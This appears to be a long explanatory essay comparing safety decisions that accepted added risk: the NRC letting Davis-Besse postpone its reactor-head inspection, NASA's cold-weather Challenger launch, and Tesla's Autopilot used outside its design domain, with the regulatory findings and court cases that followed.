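Alaska Airlines took no extra precautions when it lengthened the time between its jackscrew checks. In late 2001, by contrast, the NRC obtained several precautions in return for letting the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio postpone an inspection by about seven weeks. The precautions concerned cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the top of the reactor. When workers inspected the tubes, they found cracks, and they also found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

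### Cracks at similar plants

At Davis-Besse, water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch carries heat away from the nuclear fuel inside a steel vessel. The vessel's lid, or head, is made of about 6 inches (15 cm) of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. It has 69 tubes, called nozzles, most of which hold the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The water contains boric acid, which also helps control the reaction but can corrode carbon steel.

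Engineers had known for years that such nozzles could crack along their length and let water seep out. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks that ran almost halfway around two nozzles. These were more dangerous because they could grow until the nozzle broke off and shot out of the head, and cooling water would then pour out through the hole.

In August 2001 the NRC asked the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, the company that ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant stopped for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

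NRC staff prepared an order to shut the plant down by 31 December. The draft, attached to Travers's *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01* (2001), gives strong reasons for the shutdown. Davis-Besse was one of seven reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox. Recent inspections had found cracks and leaks in the nozzles of all six others, and three of those reactors had cracks running around a nozzle.

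FirstEnergy's own inspections gave little reason for confidence. Its workers had seen 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. Boric acid deposits hid most of the others, and the company attributed the deposits to leaks from joints higher up.

### From a draft order to an agreement

Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leaks through the wall, including the head and its nozzles, that holds in the reactor's cooling water. Operators who found one had to shut down within 36 hours. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. But GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the NRC thought it needed direct proof of a leak to enforce this rule, and it could get that proof only by shutting the plant down.

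The staff therefore based the draft order on a potentially hazardous condition. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, insisted in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003) that such an order did not require absolute proof. He was answering the agency's Inspector General, an internal watchdog who had criticised the decision.

The NRC had chosen 31 December as the deadline to give companies time to plan inspections and repairs. The Inspector General found that NRC staff could not explain why that date was safer than 1 January.

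Late in November, NRC officials told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the agency's commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade them not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy proposed a set of measures, which Travers lists in a second memorandum of the same title. The company would shut down the reactor by 16 February 2002, about six weeks earlier than it had planned, and inspect every nozzle. Until then it would take the precautions in the table. The NRC accepted the proposal on 4 December.

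In a letter, FirstEnergy claimed that the extra precautions would reduce the chance of a cracked nozzle leading to core damage. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical report from July 2002, reproduces the letter.

| Precaution | Purpose | Claimed reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the temperature of the water leaving the reactor from 605 to 598 °F | Slow the growth of cracks | 16% |
| Postpone maintenance and testing of backup cooling systems | Keep the backups available | 17% |
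| Assign a dedicated operator to one step of emergency cooling | Prevent a mistake or delay | 17% |
| Give extra training | Prevent mistakes | No separate figure |

If the three percentages were correct and independent, together they would have cut the risk by about 42%. That reduction is small compared with the uncertainty in the risk estimate. A slide that NRC staff used on 30 November gave a range of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year for the added core damage frequency without the precautions, a difference of more than 100 times.

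The NRC had firmer grounds for letting D.C. Cook unit 2, in Michigan, postpone its inspection until mid-January. The reactor had already been shut down for about a month that autumn. During that time its nozzles were not exposed to the heat and pressure that make cracks grow, so the shutdown directly offset the delay.

### What the precautions were worth

The temperature cut slowed cracking in the nozzles themselves, but only very slightly. An NRC engineer calculated that over two months it would reduce a crack's growth by less than 2 degrees of the nozzle's circumference, while the cracks at Oconee covered about 165 degrees. One official described the measures to GAO as "window dressing" and said that such a small temperature drop for seven weeks would do little for safety.

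The dedicated operator looked more useful. If a nozzle broke, pumps would automatically replace the lost water from a large outdoor tank. Before the tank ran dry, operators would have to switch the pumps to the sump, a pit at the bottom of the reactor building that collects the escaped water. The plant's risk study attributed about 80% of the risk of core damage to failure at this step, and NRC staff thought a dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly.

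By 7 December, three days after the NRC accepted the offer, NRC inspectors at the plant had learned that FirstEnergy did not plan to add staff. Each day it would give the job to an operator without an NRC licence, who would also keep doing normal rounds and other duties. An NRC risk analyst then pointed out that the whole control room crew already concentrated on the switch when it was needed, and thought that having one more person watch it would not make the plant much safer.

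The staff kept the precaution, reasoning that a briefing and a checklist would still reduce mistakes and delay. Meserve admitted that the agency should have made sure both sides understood the measures in detail, but said the misunderstanding had not affected its risk assessment. If so, the assessment had not relied on the operator, and the precaution had done little to justify postponing the inspection. A telephone call to the inspectors before 4 December could have clarified what FirstEnergy was offering.

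Postponing maintenance was probably the most sensible of the three precautions, because a pump that mechanics have taken apart cannot cool a reactor. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* objected that the industry usually defends maintenance during operation by saying it makes equipment more reliable. Both claims can be true, since a pump may need regular maintenance over several years but still be more useful intact for the next seven weeks.

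### Which risk figure counts

The NRC estimated the risk in two steps. Its staff put the chance that a nozzle would break off at 2 × 10⁻² a year, or one in 50. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that this would lead to core damage, 2.7 × 10⁻³, or about one in 370. Together they give the increase in core damage frequency:

2 × 10⁻² × 2.7 × 10⁻³ = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The 47 days from 31 December to 16 February are about 0.13 of a year, so waiting added a risk of about 7 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 140,000. The NRC quoted 5 × 10⁻⁶. It had counted seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gives 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, and told GAO that it then adjusted the result for uncertainties. It is unclear why uncertainty would lower the estimate, but the adjustment was small.

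GAO and the NRC disagreed about which figure to compare with the NRC's limit. When a plant asks to change its licence, the NRC generally refuses if the change would raise the core damage frequency by 10⁻⁵ a year or more. GAO used the yearly figure of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, more than five times the limit. In its reply, the NRC (2004) called this figure an intermediate step in the calculation, because nobody had proposed running the plant for a whole year. It argued that the increase, averaged over the year, was 5 × 10⁻⁶, within the limit.

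The NRC was right that seven weeks carry less risk than a year. But a limit on the yearly average puts little restriction on short periods of high risk. A plant could run for a week at 50 times the limit and still average just under it. (The formula for failed equipment described earlier would have allowed 68 days at this level of risk, but its 30-day cap would have ruled out a seven-week delay.)

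There is also good evidence that the staff did not treat 5 × 10⁻⁶ as a yearly figure in 2001. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* quotes their status report of 30 November, which said that the risk could exceed the normally accepted guidelines but would not be undue. GAO found no sign that the NRC had treated the figure as yearly before February 2004, by which time GAO had challenged the estimate. The staff seem to have knowingly accepted a risk above the usual limit, though the agency later argued that the risk had been below it.

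Both figures left out the possibility that leaking boric acid had corroded the head, and this omission turned out to matter much more than the choice between them. GAO's consultants, three professors of engineering, criticised the NRC for estimating only the danger from a broken nozzle.

### The hole in the head

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February as agreed. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*, FirstEnergy found cracks in three nozzles near the centre of the head and reported them on 27 February. One nozzle came loose during repairs. Workers removed about 900 pounds (400 kg) of boric acid from the head, and in early March they found a cavity about the size of a pineapple beside the loose nozzle.

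The acid had eaten through the carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining to hold in the reactor's water over an area of about 16.5 square inches (106 cm²). The lining was less than a third of an inch thick and was not designed to withstand the pressure alone. It had bulged and begun to crack.

Lowering the temperature from 605 °F to 598 °F could not have stopped the corrosion, because GAO's consultants said that boric acid could corrode the steel except at temperatures much higher than 600 °F. The precautions for the backup systems could have helped whatever the cause of the hole, but only after the head had burst. Of the measures FirstEnergy offered, only the earlier shutdown and the full inspection dealt with the corrosion, because they stopped the reactor and made people look at the head.

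The backup systems also had defects that nobody had noticed. In September 2002, FirstEnergy concluded that, after an accident, loose paint and other debris could have blocked the sump that the dedicated operator was supposed to switch the pumps to. A month later, the company found that debris in the water could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps. Postponing maintenance on those pumps kept them available but did not correct this design fault.

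### How near the plant came to an accident

In May 2004, the NRC released a preliminary estimate that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after 16 February 2002. It warned that it knew little about how fast the cracks and corrosion were growing. FirstEnergy's original shutdown date was about six weeks after 16 February, only slightly before the low end of that range.

NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) examined the year before the discovery. Its best estimate implies about a one-in-five chance that the damaged head would have let cooling water escape during that year, most likely through a small hole. The emergency systems would probably have kept the fuel cool, but their defects made this less certain. The table shows how the estimated increase in the chance of core damage grows as the analysis includes more of the plant's actual condition.

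| What the estimate covers | Added chance of core damage in one year |
|---|---|
| A nozzle breaking off, with working backup systems | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Corrosion of the head, with working backup systems | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The damaged head and nozzles, with the sump and pump defects | 6 × 10⁻³ |

In the new analysis, the risk from a broken nozzle alone over six weeks' operation was 6 × 10⁻⁶, close to the NRC's 2001 figure. The NRC's estimate was therefore reasonable for that hazard, but it left out almost all of the danger the plant was in.

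The final figure of six in 1,000 is rough, and different assumptions gave values from about two to more than 30 in 1,000. When the NRC (2004) published a preliminary estimate, it ranked only four events at American plants since 1979 as more dangerous. One was the Three Mile Island accident, and another was a loss of cooling water at Davis-Besse in 1985. The agency said the estimate did not cover the chance of a radioactive release, because the concrete building around the reactor was undamaged.

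### Could the NRC have known?

The NRC's main defence was that FirstEnergy had given it poor information. Regulations require plants to give the agency complete and accurate information. NRC staff believed workers had cleaned the head during earlier shutdowns. At the six similar plants, leaks had left only small amounts of dry boric acid, which does not corrode steel. An NRC task force concluded that the agency might have found the damage a few months earlier if FirstEnergy's information had been accurate.

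GAO replied that NRC officials already had some of this information and could have asked for the rest. There had been several warnings:

- **Leakage.** After repairs in 1999, the plant was still losing 0.15 to 0.25 gallons of water a minute from unidentified leaks, compared with 0.06 or less a few years earlier. The limit was 1 gallon a minute, so the NRC did not press the matter. FirstEnergy later estimated the leak beside the cavity at only 0.025 gallons a minute.
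- **Boric acid in the air.** Workers had to clean the reactor building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, when previously they had seldom needed to. FirstEnergy made the cleaning a routine job.
- **Rust.** Particles of iron oxide collected in the filters of the radiation monitors. In 2000, a FirstEnergy official said, he showed an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have thought them significant.

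None of these proved that the head was corroding, and some of the leakage had other causes. But the NRC's staff had already decided that FirstEnergy's records of its 1998 and 2000 inspections were too poor to rely on, so they made their estimate of the nozzle risk more pessimistic. They did not ask what lay under the deposits that had hidden the nozzles. Someone could have reviewed the photographs and the rust in the filters while the plant was running, at almost no cost.

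In an internal memo of December 1994, the NRC recognised that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but set the problem aside because it estimated that the damage would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. FirstEnergy later concluded that the nozzle beside the cavity had probably leaked for six to eight years. The estimate was fairly accurate, but it could be used to protect a plant only if someone knew when the leak had begun.

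### If the plant had shut down in December

The NRC pointed out that inspectors would have found the same corrosion on 31 December. This is almost certainly true because the cavity took years to form, so the postponement did not cause the damage. It did expose people to the danger for seven more weeks. If the later estimate of 6 × 10⁻³ is spread evenly over the year, those weeks carried a risk of about 8 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 150 times the figure the NRC had used. The real ratio may have been higher because the head was at its weakest by then.

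Meserve thought it unfair to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody knew about. The staff had agreed unanimously that the cracks would pose no significant safety concern before 16 February, and the cracks turned out to be of the kind and size they had predicted. GAO partly accepted this argument. It did not "necessarily question the decision" given what the NRC knew at the time, but strongly criticised how the agency had reached it.

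The NRC had assessed the postponement using its guidance for licence changes, which contains five safety principles. In September 2001, staff thought that Davis-Besse met only one of them. GAO found no formal analysis of how FirstEnergy's measures had changed that, and no record of the meeting at which the NRC made its decision. The agency did not explain the decision in writing until December 2002. It then described all three barriers against a release of radiation as intact and reliable, although its staff had written in their slides of 30 November 2001 that one was probably degraded.

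The missing records also make it hard to determine the NRC's motive. The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve denied this and said that the NRC considers costs only once it is satisfied about safety. GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute either account.

The two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million in repairs, other work and replacement electricity. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, the company also paid more than $5 million in NRC fines, the NRC's largest at the time, and $28 million under a settlement with the Department of Justice. The NRC tightened its inspection rules for cracks and boric acid, and many plants replaced their vessel heads with ones made of more resistant alloys.

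GAO also wanted the NRC to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, including how good the evidence must be and how much weight each safety factor should get. The NRC refused, saying that its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases and that senior managers could decide the rest after consulting the staff.

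## Challenger: a launch colder than any before it

NASA, the US space agency, added no precautions when it launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, in air 15 °F colder than at any earlier shuttle launch. The NRC had at least obtained several at Davis-Besse, though most were weak. A rubber seal in one of Challenger's two booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended waiting for warmer weather.

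### A race between the seal and the gap

Each booster was a steel tube of solid fuel that workers assembled from four segments at the launch site. At each of the three joints between segments, called field joints, the lower edge of one segment fitted into a U-shaped slot around the top of the one below. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inch (7 mm) thick, ran around each joint. The primary ring was supposed to seal the joint, the secondary ring was the backup, and putty shielded both from the burning fuel.

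According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the rising pressure at ignition pushed on the putty, which compressed the air behind it, and the air forced the primary ring into the gap between the steel surfaces. The same pressure also bent the steel and could widen the gap by up to 0.029 inch (0.7 mm) within 0.6 seconds, so the ring had to seal before the gap opened too far.

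Cold rubber is harder and slower to regain its shape. The commission found that a squeezed O-ring at 75 °F (24 °C) springs back five times as readily as one at 30 °F (−1 °C). Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack, and using a warm one to pushing in a sponge. The cold affected both the primary and backup rings, so the backup was most likely to fail when the primary did.

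### Six waivers

The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. Inspectors found the first burned ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA and Thiokol responded to such damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable. In 1984 they relied on a calculation that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and on a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inch still sealed. That left a margin of about 5%, although in a later test a ring missing 0.125 inch also sealed.

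In April 1985, 0.171 inch of a primary O-ring burned away in the joint between a booster and its nozzle, and the ring never sealed. The secondary O-ring held, but it had started to burn too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, the constraint should have stopped launches until engineers solved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude it would not happen on the next flight.

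This was a stopping condition, but Mulloy could also waive it, and did for each of the next six flights. He testified that he checked each time whether the latest damage was still within past experience. That test is easier to pass, because every damaged ring that survives a flight widens the range of damage that counts as past experience. Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed, so the shuttle flew without even a recorded waiver.

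Mulloy did order one precaution for the nozzle joints, a stronger leak check. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings, and had gradually raised the pressure because putty could hide a leak. But the air also blew holes in the putty through which jets of hot gas could reach the ring. Nozzle rings showed damage on 12% of flights checked at 50 pounds per square inch and 88% of flights checked at 200. Each group had only eight flights, but witnesses from both NASA and Thiokol said they had known the check could cause damage.

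### What the engineers knew on 27 January

The forecast for the planned launch time was 26 °F (−3 °C). On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at about 53 °F (12 °C). On that flight, hot gas had passed the primary O-ring in two field joints and left black soot behind it. The engineers also had some results from tests at lower temperatures.

| Test | Temperature | Result | Main weakness |
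|---|---|---|---|
| Three firings of full-size motors | 40–49 °F | No seal damage | The motors lay on their sides, and workers smoothed the putty first |
| Squeezed ring on a test bench | 50 °F | Did not regain contact with the metal in ten minutes | No gas pressure to help it seal |
| Two tests of a ring under gas pressure | 30 °F | The ring sealed | The ring was not in a real joint |

Taken together, these results were ambiguous. No test combined a cold ring, a real joint and putty as it would be at launch.

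NASA had certified the motor for 40 to 90 °F, but Mulloy said this range applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was about 55 °F. By that reading, the launch was within the certified range, although it was much colder than any earlier launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, objected that so much fuel would cool by only a few degrees even in extreme cold, so a limit on the fuel's average temperature could not protect the joint. No launch rule covered the temperature of the joint itself.

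The Presidential Commission used testimony to reconstruct that evening's telephone conference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the rings below 53 °F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch limit the night before a flight, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

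Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. A senior manager then told Lund to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not, although NASA had officially stopped counting on the secondary ring in 1982.

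Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly. That night he felt that he had to prove they would fail, and he could not. Such proof is almost impossible to give when nobody has tested the system in the conditions at issue. Hardy thought the discussion was no different from many others before launches, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. The launch director and the shuttle programme's top officials never heard about the engineers' objections, and the launch director said afterwards that he would not have launched if he had.

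### The flights missing from the chart

During the conference, the participants compared temperatures only for the flights with damaged field-joint seals. These seven flights, at temperatures from 53 to 75 °F, showed no clear pattern. The coldest had the most damage, but the warmest had two damaged rings. Boisjoly argued that the soot on the cold flight was blacker and more extensive, but he had no figures to support his view that cold was the cause.

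Including the flights without damage shows how damage varied with temperature. The commission counted damage on all four flights at 63 °F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 °F or above. One of those 20 should not count, because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the seven damaged flights among the 23 inspected would include all four of the coldest would be about one in 250.

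In a 1989 analysis, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley wrote that the participants left out the flights without O-ring damage because they thought these contained no information about the effect of temperature. In *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo course sheet that reprints the analysis's introduction, Cherry wonders whether people would have drawn the right conclusion from the incomplete chart if the 75 °F flight had had one damaged O-ring instead of two.

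Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, blamed Thiokol's engineers for not drawing a more convincing chart. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* evaluates this charge, starting from the principle that people are not to blame for what they could not reasonably be expected to prevent. Boisjoly later said the engineers did not have the relevant data before the launch. They also had only an afternoon to prepare. The commission blamed both organisations for never carrying out the analysis, which they could have done at any time in the previous year.

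### Estimating the risk at 31 °F

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley asked what a proper analysis could have told NASA that night. They used the 23 flights with recovered boosters, each of which had six primary rings in its field joints, and assumed a joint temperature of 31 °F (−1 °C) at launch. Their method, logistic regression, assumes that the odds of damage to a ring change by a fixed percentage with each degree. Fitted to the list of flights in Simonoff (1999), the model is

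ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 *T*

where *p* is the chance of damage to one ring and *T* is the joint temperature in °F. Each degree of warming cuts the odds of damage by about 11%. The last column below gives the range of values that are reasonably consistent with the data, provided the model is right.

| Joint temperature | Estimated chance of damage to a ring | 95% confidence interval |
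|---|---|---|
| 75 °F | 3% | 1–8% |
| 60 °F | 14% | 7–26% |
| 53 °F | 26% | 9–56% |
| 31 °F | 82% | 16–99% |

A leak can destroy a shuttle only if gas gets past both the primary and the secondary ring. Dalal and colleagues estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31 °F and at least 2% at 60 °F.

These figures are much less certain for 31 °F than for 60 °F. The earlier flights covered a range of 28 degrees, and Challenger launched at 22 degrees below the coldest of them. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) call this an "enormous extrapolation" in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*. The interval for 31 °F covers most of the possible values, even assuming that the same curve continues into the cold. Another curve could fit the 23 flights equally well and give a very different estimate at 31 °F. For example, the rubber might stiffen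 abruptly near freezing, which data from warm days would not show. The loss of Challenger does not confirm the 13% either, since one failure is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

The analysis would still have been useful, because it shows that the risk rose as the temperature fell and that nobody had grounds to call it low at 31 °F. Even the bottom of the interval, 16%, is more than double the average damage rate on earlier flights, 6.5%. NASA could have seen that a delay was worthwhile whether the chance of disaster was 5% or 50%.

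The estimates also cast doubt on Thiokol's proposed limit of 53 °F. That was the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight, but the joint was not known to work at that temperature, and that flight had suffered the worst field-joint damage up to then. Even at 60 °F, the estimated chance of losing the shuttle was 2%, a risk hardly anyone would accept for a passenger aircraft. Waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the extra danger from the cold, but the joint would still have needed a new design.

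NASA was not used to probabilistic risk analysis, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that the agency's resistance to it contributed to the accident. The article quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything".

### Precautions other than waiting

On the night of 27 January, there was probably no adequate substitute for a delay. The usual kinds of compensating control fail here for different reasons:

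- **Inspection.** Workers could see the condition of the rings only by taking the booster apart, and a ring in perfect condition would still have been cold.
- **Monitoring.** Nobody can shut down a solid rocket once it is burning, so a warning of a leak would have come too late.
- **A fallback.** The secondary ring was just as cold, and the crew had no means of escape while the boosters fired.
- **Stronger parts.** In August 1985, Thompson had recommended thicker metal shims and larger O-rings as quick ways to reduce the risk. NASA could not have fitted either overnight.

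Heating the joints would have addressed the actual hazard, and NASA installed electric heaters when it redesigned the joint after the accident. But Challenger had none, and an improvised heater beside a fueled rocket would have needed its own testing.

NASA could have delayed the launch at little risk to the crew. Early the previous evening, Thiokol's engineers had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m., about two hours late, when the air was at 36 °F and the coldest part of the failed joint was at about 28 °F. A few more hours might not have warmed the joint enough, so NASA would probably have had to wait for another day.

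### How damage came to look normal

The best-known explanation for the launch is the normalization of deviance, which sociologist Diane Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People repeatedly accept a departure from what they expected until it no longer seems like one. In her account, engineers and managers studied each new sign of damage, found a technical reason to accept it, and used that decision as the baseline for the next. Alaska Airlines lengthened its maintenance intervals in similar small steps.

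Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed the rules, which gave more weight to numbers than to an engineer's judgement, and did not knowingly break them to keep to the schedule. Some of the testimony supports her. Mulloy said he did not take Thiokol's concerns to the head of the shuttle programme because the flight broke no launch limit and needed no waiver.

The commission put more weight on pressure and on bad decisions by managers. It concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of the Marshall center, the commission believed that managers at both organisations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the repeated flights with damaged rings to Russian roulette.

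Another difficulty for Vaughan's account is that some engineers never saw the damage as normal. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, called the joint design unacceptable in 1977. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a failure could kill people, and by December another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, was telling colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors. Managers also broke at least one rule by not reporting launch constraints to a higher level, as NASA required.

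Vaughan's account explains the years of flights with damaged seals better than it explains the final evening. Even Boisjoly had gone along with those flights, and he testified that he was comfortable flying as long as conditions stayed within past experience. The cold was outside that experience, and the engineers had not come to accept the risk it posed, but their managers overruled them.

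## Driver assistance used on roads it was not designed for, and robotaxis withdrawn from freeways

Makers of automated cars usually write down where their systems should operate, whereas no launch rule covered the temperature of Challenger's booster joints. The makers differ in who has to keep the car within those limits. Tesla left this to the drivers using its Autopilot system, while Waymo has to do it itself because its taxis have no driver.

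A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, such as dry, divided roads with clear lane markings and no crossings. In the United States, manufacturers set this domain for driver assistance systems, and no federal authority approves it before sale, so it is not a certified limit. Driverless taxis in California, however, need state permits, which officials can restrict.

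The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. Autopilot is a level 2 system, which steers and controls the car's speed, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Waymo's cars are level 4, which means the system does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for and must bring the car to a safe state by itself if it can't continue. The driver therefore has to enforce the limits of a level 2 system unless the manufacturer builds them into the software, while the system and the company that operates it are responsible for enforcing them at level 4.

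### Autopilot and crossing traffic

Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use Autopilot's steering only on limited-access highways, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps, but they could also switch it on along many other roads. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated three crashes in which the Tesla driver died.

| Crash | Type of road | What happened | Hands on the wheel |
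|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Highway with crossings | The car went under a truck that was turning across its path | Detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot use |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Freeway | The car steered out of its lane and hit a barrier at about 71 mph | Not detected in the last 6 seconds |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Highway with crossings | The car went under a crossing truck at about 69 mph | Not detected in the last 8 seconds or so |

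In both Florida crashes, a truck crossed the Tesla's path and the Tesla did not brake. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to respond reliably to crossing vehicles, which are rare on roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps. The NTSB attributed the crashes to the truck drivers' failure to yield and to the car drivers' inattention and overreliance on automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the system let drivers stop paying attention.

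In September 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards to restrict driver assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked for better ways of sensing whether the driver was engaged. The other five had replied by February 2020, but Tesla had not. During the investigation of the Delray Beach crash, Tesla told the NTSB that such limits did not apply to a level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. The NTSB disagreed and named Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot as a contributing factor in that crash.

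Tesla's argument has some merit, because ordinary cruise control also works on any road, and a driver can see fog or a broken traffic light that a map would not show. But drivers usually cannot see the limits of the software. Autopilot could pass hundreds of crossings without trouble because no truck was in the way, and a driver might reasonably take this as evidence that it could handle crossings.

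A technical fix was also available. General Motors limited its Super Cruise system, introduced in 2017, to divided highways that the company had mapped. A similar limit would probably have prevented Autopilot from operating at Williston and Delray Beach. It would not have helped at Mountain View, where the driver was on a freeway and had probably been playing a game on a phone.

### The federal investigation and the recall

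In August 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a defect investigation after finding 11 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance crashed at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. Investigators gathered crash reports, vehicle logs and video, tested cars, and compared Tesla's Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems.

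When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half, for example because the data were too thin or another driver was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. These crashes killed 14 people.
- In 145, the car left a road with poor grip, such as a wet one.
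- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. An interim review in June 2022 covered 106 crashes. In about a quarter of them, the main factor seemed to be drivers' use of Autopilot where the manual warned of limitations, such as on roads without controlled access or in rain.

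These counts show that crashes happened repeatedly in the same way, but they cannot show whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less common overall. That would require knowing the miles driven with and without it on similar roads. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier in the industry because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could turn on almost anywhere.

Tesla did not agree with the analysis by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but in December 2023 it recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. A software update made the warnings more prominent and added checks for drivers who used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways or near traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings temporarily lost access to the feature. But after the update, drivers could still use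 automatic steering on roads it was not designed for.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry to determine whether the remedy was adequate. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily opt out again. The agency soon counted 20 crashes among cars that had received the update. These crashes show that the problem persisted, but without mileage data, they don't show whether crashes became less frequent.

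### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. Ta Nea's *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026) reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

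The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways and had chosen not to stop people from using it elsewhere. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

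Tesla's point about the accelerator matters in some cases. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas crash in which a driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, then hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. A limit on where Autopilot works would do little to prevent that kind of mistake. In Key Largo, however, McGee was relying on the car while looking for a phone, on a road for which Tesla had not designed Autopilot.

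A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in early 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, or about $129 million. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that the award could discourage innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The case was still before the court on 9 November 2026, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

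### Is the driver's attention an adequate control?

An attentive driver is, in principle, a good compensating control, because someone who sees a truck pull out can brake for it whether or not the software detects it. But few people can watch a machine do a job well for half an hour and stay ready to correct it within seconds.

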